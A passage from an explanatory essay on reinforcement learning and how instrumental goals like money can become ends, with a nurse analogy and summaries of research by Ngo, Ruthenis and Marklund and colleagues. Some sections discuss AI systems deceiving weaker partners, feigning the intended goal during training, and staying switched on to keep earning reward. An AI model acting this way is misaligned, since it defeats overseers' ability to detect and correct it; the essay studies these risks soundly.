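where γ is the discount factor. At each step the agent gains the estimate for the situation it enters and gives up the estimate for the one it leaves. Over a plan that runs from *s*₀ to *s*ₕ, the extra payments add up to

[γ*L*(*s*₁) − *L*(*s*₀)] + γ[γ*L*(*s*₂) − *L*(*s*₁)] + … = γ^*h* *L*(*s*ₕ) − *L*(*s*₀)

Every estimate in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. This leaves the discounted estimate for the end of the plan, minus a term that is the same for every plan because they all start from the same place. If the agent plans without limit, the discounted estimate also shrinks to zero, and the best course of action is the same as under the original reward.

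Suppose the nurse's savings are worth 10 points to her now, 20 next year and 30 the year after, and γ is 0.9. She gets 8 extra points in the first year and 7 in the second, and those 7 are worth 6.3 today. The total is 14.3, the same as 0.81 × 30 − 10. If she later loses the savings, she gives the points back, so she can't gain points by earning and losing the same money repeatedly.

A perfect estimate fully makes up for a short planning horizon. It equals all the reward the agent could still collect after the plan ends, so adding it to the rewards within the plan gives the plan's true worth. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore chooses as well as one that looks a thousand steps ahead. In the lookahead bound given earlier, ε is zero, so the loss is zero at any depth. The agent's goal is unchanged because the estimate is calculated from the original rewards. Similarly, a nurse who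 knew exactly how much painting time each pound would bring could decide about an extra shift by looking at her bank balance and still be working for the sake of painting.

Other changes to the reward can create preferences that no estimate can. Suppose the nurse could earn the same sum in the same time at a private clinic or a public hospital, and enjoys both jobs equally. A new desire for prestige can make her prefer the clinic, but an estimate attached to her final balance cannot, because she starts and ends with the same balance either way.

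This extra freedom can help an agent whose planning is rough. Sorg and colleagues tested planners in a small maze with eight pits, each of which sent the agent back to the start. One planner considered only two randomly sampled outcomes of each action. With a freely designed reward, it came close to the best possible performance at every depth tested. It did worse with stored estimates, and even a perfect estimate worked better when the planner looked one step ahead than when it looked three, because sampling errors build up over longer plans. A changed reward has no advantage over a good estimate if a short horizon is the agent's only defect, but it can stay just as useful as the agent looks further ahead if the planning itself contains errors.

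### Goals that people choose by habit

People seem to attach stored estimates to the ends of their plans. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016), Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues extended the two-step game to three steps. Players planned up to the second step and relied on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for the second step too.

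Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, asked whether people also store the choice of a goal. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) describe the design in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. On each turn, a player chose between two of four numbered actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen and the other two to a red one, so the choice revealed which colour the player was aiming for. Occasionally an action led to a green screen instead, and all four actions were equally likely to do this.

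Suppose a player chooses action 1, aiming for blue, but lands on green and wins a reward. A planner learns nothing from this about whether to aim for blue or red. A habit attached to the action would make the player more likely to repeat action 1, but not to choose action 3, which also aims for blue. Yet in several experiments, a reward on green affected whether players then chose action 3. The reward had apparently strengthened the goal of reaching blue, even though the player had not reached it.

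Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who tries to get interviews every day. The goal has worked well before, so she doesn't need to reconsider it each morning, but she still has to plan how to reach a president one day and a dissident the next. Similarly, the nurse might aim out of habit to earn more each month, and then think hard about how to do it. Her plans stay flexible, so she has stored more than an action, but this doesn't show that she wants money for itself. Nothing in the experiment suggests that players came to want blue screens for their own sake.

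But these habits can be hard to drop. In the experiments in *Habits of thought* (Morris, 2022), stored goals were harder to drop than stored skills. People kept setting a goal that had brought rewards even when they knew the rewards no longer mattered, and they kept bringing previously rewarded options to mind. But when they chose between chunked sequences of button presses, they relied only on planning.

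Morris argues that such habits make planning manageable by narrowing what a person has to consider, which fits the idea that people cache because their computation is limited. Kool and colleagues predict that people would choose goals by habit less often if more money were at stake. In a related game, people did plan more when the stakes were five times higher, but only in a version where planning earned them more.

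A more recent experiment found less rigidity. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024), 86 people viewed fields of coloured, moving shapes, and a cue told them whether to judge colour, shape or direction. Correct answers earned money 85 per cent of the time under one of these rules and 15 per cent under the others. After a six-minute break, the researchers removed the rewards and told people so. People were still slightly more accurate and about 1.7 per cent faster under the rule that had paid well, but they showed no sign of finding it harder to switch to the other rules. Because people followed a cue rather than choosing the rule themselves, the experiment measured how well they carried out a goal, not how much they wanted it.

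### Friendship and the cost of calculation

Most people value their friends for their own sake. According to an argument made on an AI forum, this is partly because calculating one's own advantage is difficult. It takes a lot of thought, and other people catch those who do it badly. Simply caring about one's friends takes much less effort, so it can compete with constant calculation. By this argument, people with much more mental capacity would lie more and calculate their own advantage more often. An AI system with far more capacity could also keep calculating, so it would have less need for values such as caring about friends.

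The argument's author has doubts about it. However large a mind is, some problems will take too much computation to work out in full, and simple rules or values will do better on those. The author also suggests that a sufficiently capable mind might decide how rough its answer to each problem can be, which would leave no sharp line between calculating and relying on a value.

The argument also depends on how well others can calculate. In an invented example, a lie gains 2 points if it succeeds and loses 30 if someone discovers it. A person who is caught one time in ten loses 1.2 points per lie on average, so honesty is the better policy. An AI system that people catch only one time in fifty gains 1.36 points per lie. But equally capable AI systems may catch it one time in ten, and against them it would lose 1.2 points again. Extra capacity would then favour deceiving weaker partners more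 than equals.

Even if the argument is right about which values would form, it doesn't settle what happens to a value that already exists. Someone who truly cares about her friends and suddenly becomes able to think faster has no obvious reason to start exploiting them, and might just become better at helping them.

### How reflection can change a goal

A wish for simplicity can change values too. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes agents that come to see several of their old values as special cases of one simpler, broader value. Ngo thinks this involves a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which means keeping the values one already has. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, whose main concern is to maximise welfare. She might then conclude that honesty is only a means, and lie whenever it is useful. This change turns an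 end into a means, the reverse of what may happen to the nurse.

Ngo used to think the main trade-off was between simplicity and speed, since working out every action from one broad principle takes a long time. He changed his mind because an agent can cache instrumental goals and follow them in most cases. On this view, a capable agent would still cache these goals, but the need for speed would have less influence on what it ultimately valued.

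He also expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people. Human brains are much more limited in size and data, so they need simplicity more. This complicates the friendship argument, because a mind with more room might keep many separate values that a smaller mind would have to merge. Whether people would welcome any of those values would depend on which ones it had learned.

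Another of Ngo's examples is closer to the nurse's case. Suppose an AI system learns to value resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is also simpler, the broader value may disappear. He calls this value concretization. It can happen when training never distinguishes the narrow value from the broad one, even if the system has plenty of time to think.

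One commenter objected that an agent has no reason to replace its ultimate values with simpler ones. It might use a simple value for quick decisions, but it would periodically revisit its original values. The commenter thought that humans forget which of their goals are only means to other goals, and that an ideal agent never would. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to settle hard cases, so working out what they mean can change them. The nurse may have the same difficulty. It's hard for her to decide whether to take an extra shift based on wanting "a good life", whereas money is easy to count, which may be part of its appeal.

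In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis starts from habits instead of values. In his model, training first gives an agent many rules of thumb and later an ability to plan. The planner studies the agent's own habits, works out what they seem to be for, and combines them into broader goals. The agent then stops caring about the narrower goals. His example is a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows. Once the man decides that he really values status, he will happily swap them for yachts and champagne.

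On this account, a skill can turn into a value. If the nurse compares prices, takes extra shifts and saves every month, she might conclude from her own behaviour that she wants money. Ruthenis accepts that even a knack for folding blankets would count as the beginnings of a value, though a very weak one. An agent with many routines for winning at chess could more plausibly conclude that it values winning.

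Ruthenis thinks an agent can sometimes undo the change by recalling the urges a value came from and combining them differently. He suspects this may be easier for an AI system whose weights no longer change, because its original rules of thumb remain in place. In people, a new value can gradually take over the rewards that reinforced the old ones.

In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Ruthenis argues that varied training pushes agents towards becoming wrapper-minds, which aim all their planning directly at one fixed goal. Ruthenis accepts that rules of thumb are faster and often work just as well. But in sufficiently varied environments, any substitute for the rewarded goal will fail somewhere, and training will correct the agent when it does. If the nurse sometimes lived where people traded only by barter, saving money would fail her there, and she would do better to aim directly at having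 time to paint.

A critic replied that this confuses how an agent makes decisions with what it wants. A single-minded agent that wanted something else could still behave perfectly throughout training if it understood that doing so served its own goal. It would then behave just like an agent with the intended goal, so training could not separate the two. Ruthenis agreed that the agent would probably end up with an imperfect substitute for the intended goal, but he expected more varied training to bring the substitute closer to it. The critic saw no strong reason to expect this. Varied training is a reasonable way to expose a confusion between money and what it buys, but it can only correct mistakes that show up in behaviour.

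### When a means earns its own reward

Rewarding a means can help an agent achieve the end. Singh and colleagues simulated an agent that had to find boxes, open them and immediately eat the food inside. They tried 54,000 ways of rewarding it and judged each by how much the agent ate. The best ones made opening a box more rewarding than being hungry. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first half of the agent's life, so the reward gave it a reason to practise opening them. Some other rewards made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it ate less.

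*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how little of this reward can do harm. Its example has three situations, which fit the nurse's life if time passes in weeks. An ordinary week is worth 0 points to her. If she looks for extra work, she finds it about one week in a hundred. A week of extra work is unpleasant and loses her 1 point, but it pays for a painting holiday worth 200 points the week after, and then she returns to ordinary life. She can also stay in the extra work for as long as she likes.

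The best plan is to take the work, go on holiday and start again. Each round lasts 102 weeks on average and brings 199 points, or about 1.95 a week. But if she comes to value the earning itself, so that a week of extra work feels worth 10 points, staying in the work seems better than going on holiday, which seems to bring only 210 points every 102 weeks, or about 2.06 a week. So she never takes the holiday. By her original standard, she then loses a point every week, the worst possible average.

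Any value above about 2 points for a week of work, only 1 per cent of what the holiday is worth, would have had the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove this more generally for their three-situation example. They mix the true reward with the value of each situation, meaning how much it helps to bring later rewards. However small the share of value, the mixture produces the worst result if the end is valuable enough and comes rarely enough. With the nurse's numbers, a share of 2 per cent is enough.

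A stored estimate would not have trapped her. In the telescoping sum, she gains points when she starts the extra work and loses them when she leaves it, so staying another week adds nothing. She gets trapped when she receives the value of a means again every week, as if it were a reward.

More skilful planning doesn't help her either. If she tossed a coin each week to decide whether to stay or move on, she would average about 0.98 points by her original standard. She gets −1 by planning perfectly for slightly wrong rewards.

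AI systems can acquire such rewards from people, because developers often train them on human choices, and people choose things partly for their expected consequences. If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, a system may infer that she prefers the taste. Marklund and colleagues prove that one common method, when applied to comparisons between single steps, learns how useful a situation is for the future instead of how rewarding it is in itself. With longer comparisons, it learns a mixture of the two.

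In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In one experiment, an agent trained on rewards learned from people stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Similarly, if an agent that people want to shut down earns reward for each step towards shutting down, it may stay on so that it can keep taking such steps.

Their proof covers only the three-situation example, and they expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real systems. They think the danger is greatest where it is hard to reach the end often but easy to repeat a low-reward means to it. Many everyday tasks are different. If the nurse could go on holiday every other week, a small liking for extra work would do her little harm.

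### What more deliberation can correct

Spare time to think helps people correct stored estimates. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto in which people first learned that action A paid better than action B. In a later phase, they learned that the place A led to had become worse than the place B led to. Many then switched towards B, although they had never experienced the whole sequence with the new rewards. Doing a second task during the later phase reduced the switching, and a short rest restored some of it. Kool and colleagues think people used the rest to replay what they knew and update their stored values.

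This worked because people were still trying to earn the same rewards. Once a means has become an end, the agent has no further goal to check it against, and more computation helps it pursue the new end. An AlphaZero-style program whose only goal is to win can discover by searching that capturing a queen would lose the game. If capturing queens has become a goal in itself, a deeper search will help the program capture more of them.

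In the lookahead bound, too, errors in a stored estimate matter less as the agent looks further ahead, but a changed goal affects the reward at every step. If each reward is wrong by up to δ, the agent may lose as much as 2δ/(1 − γ) even if it plans perfectly and without limit. With γ at 0.9, for example, the agent can lose 2 points from an error of 0.1 points per step.

The objection is strongest when the new goal has completely replaced the old one. The nurse may well want money and still want to paint. If she deliberates, she could see that the two conflict, and she might remember why she started saving. But she still might not choose painting, because she now values money for its own sake. Ngo's example of honesty shows that reflection can also turn an end back into a means, though the utilitarian in that example judges honesty by another value she holds.

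Researchers could test whether AI agents have stored estimates or changed goals by training them in an environment where coins always buy something else they pursue, then making the coins worthless and telling the agents so. Agents with stored estimates should collect fewer coins when given more inference compute, because they can work out that coins are now useless. Agents whose goal has changed to collecting coins should collect at least as many with the extra compute, and collect them more efficiently.

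The timing of the extra computation therefore matters more for values than for skills. The simulated bird that could foresee every worm suggests that a developer has less reason to reward an agent for means to an end if the developer knows from the start that the agent will be able to plan far ahead. Inference compute added after training comes too late to prevent the agent from learning to value those means for their own sake. If training has already taught it to want money in this way, the extra compute will mainly make it better at getting money.
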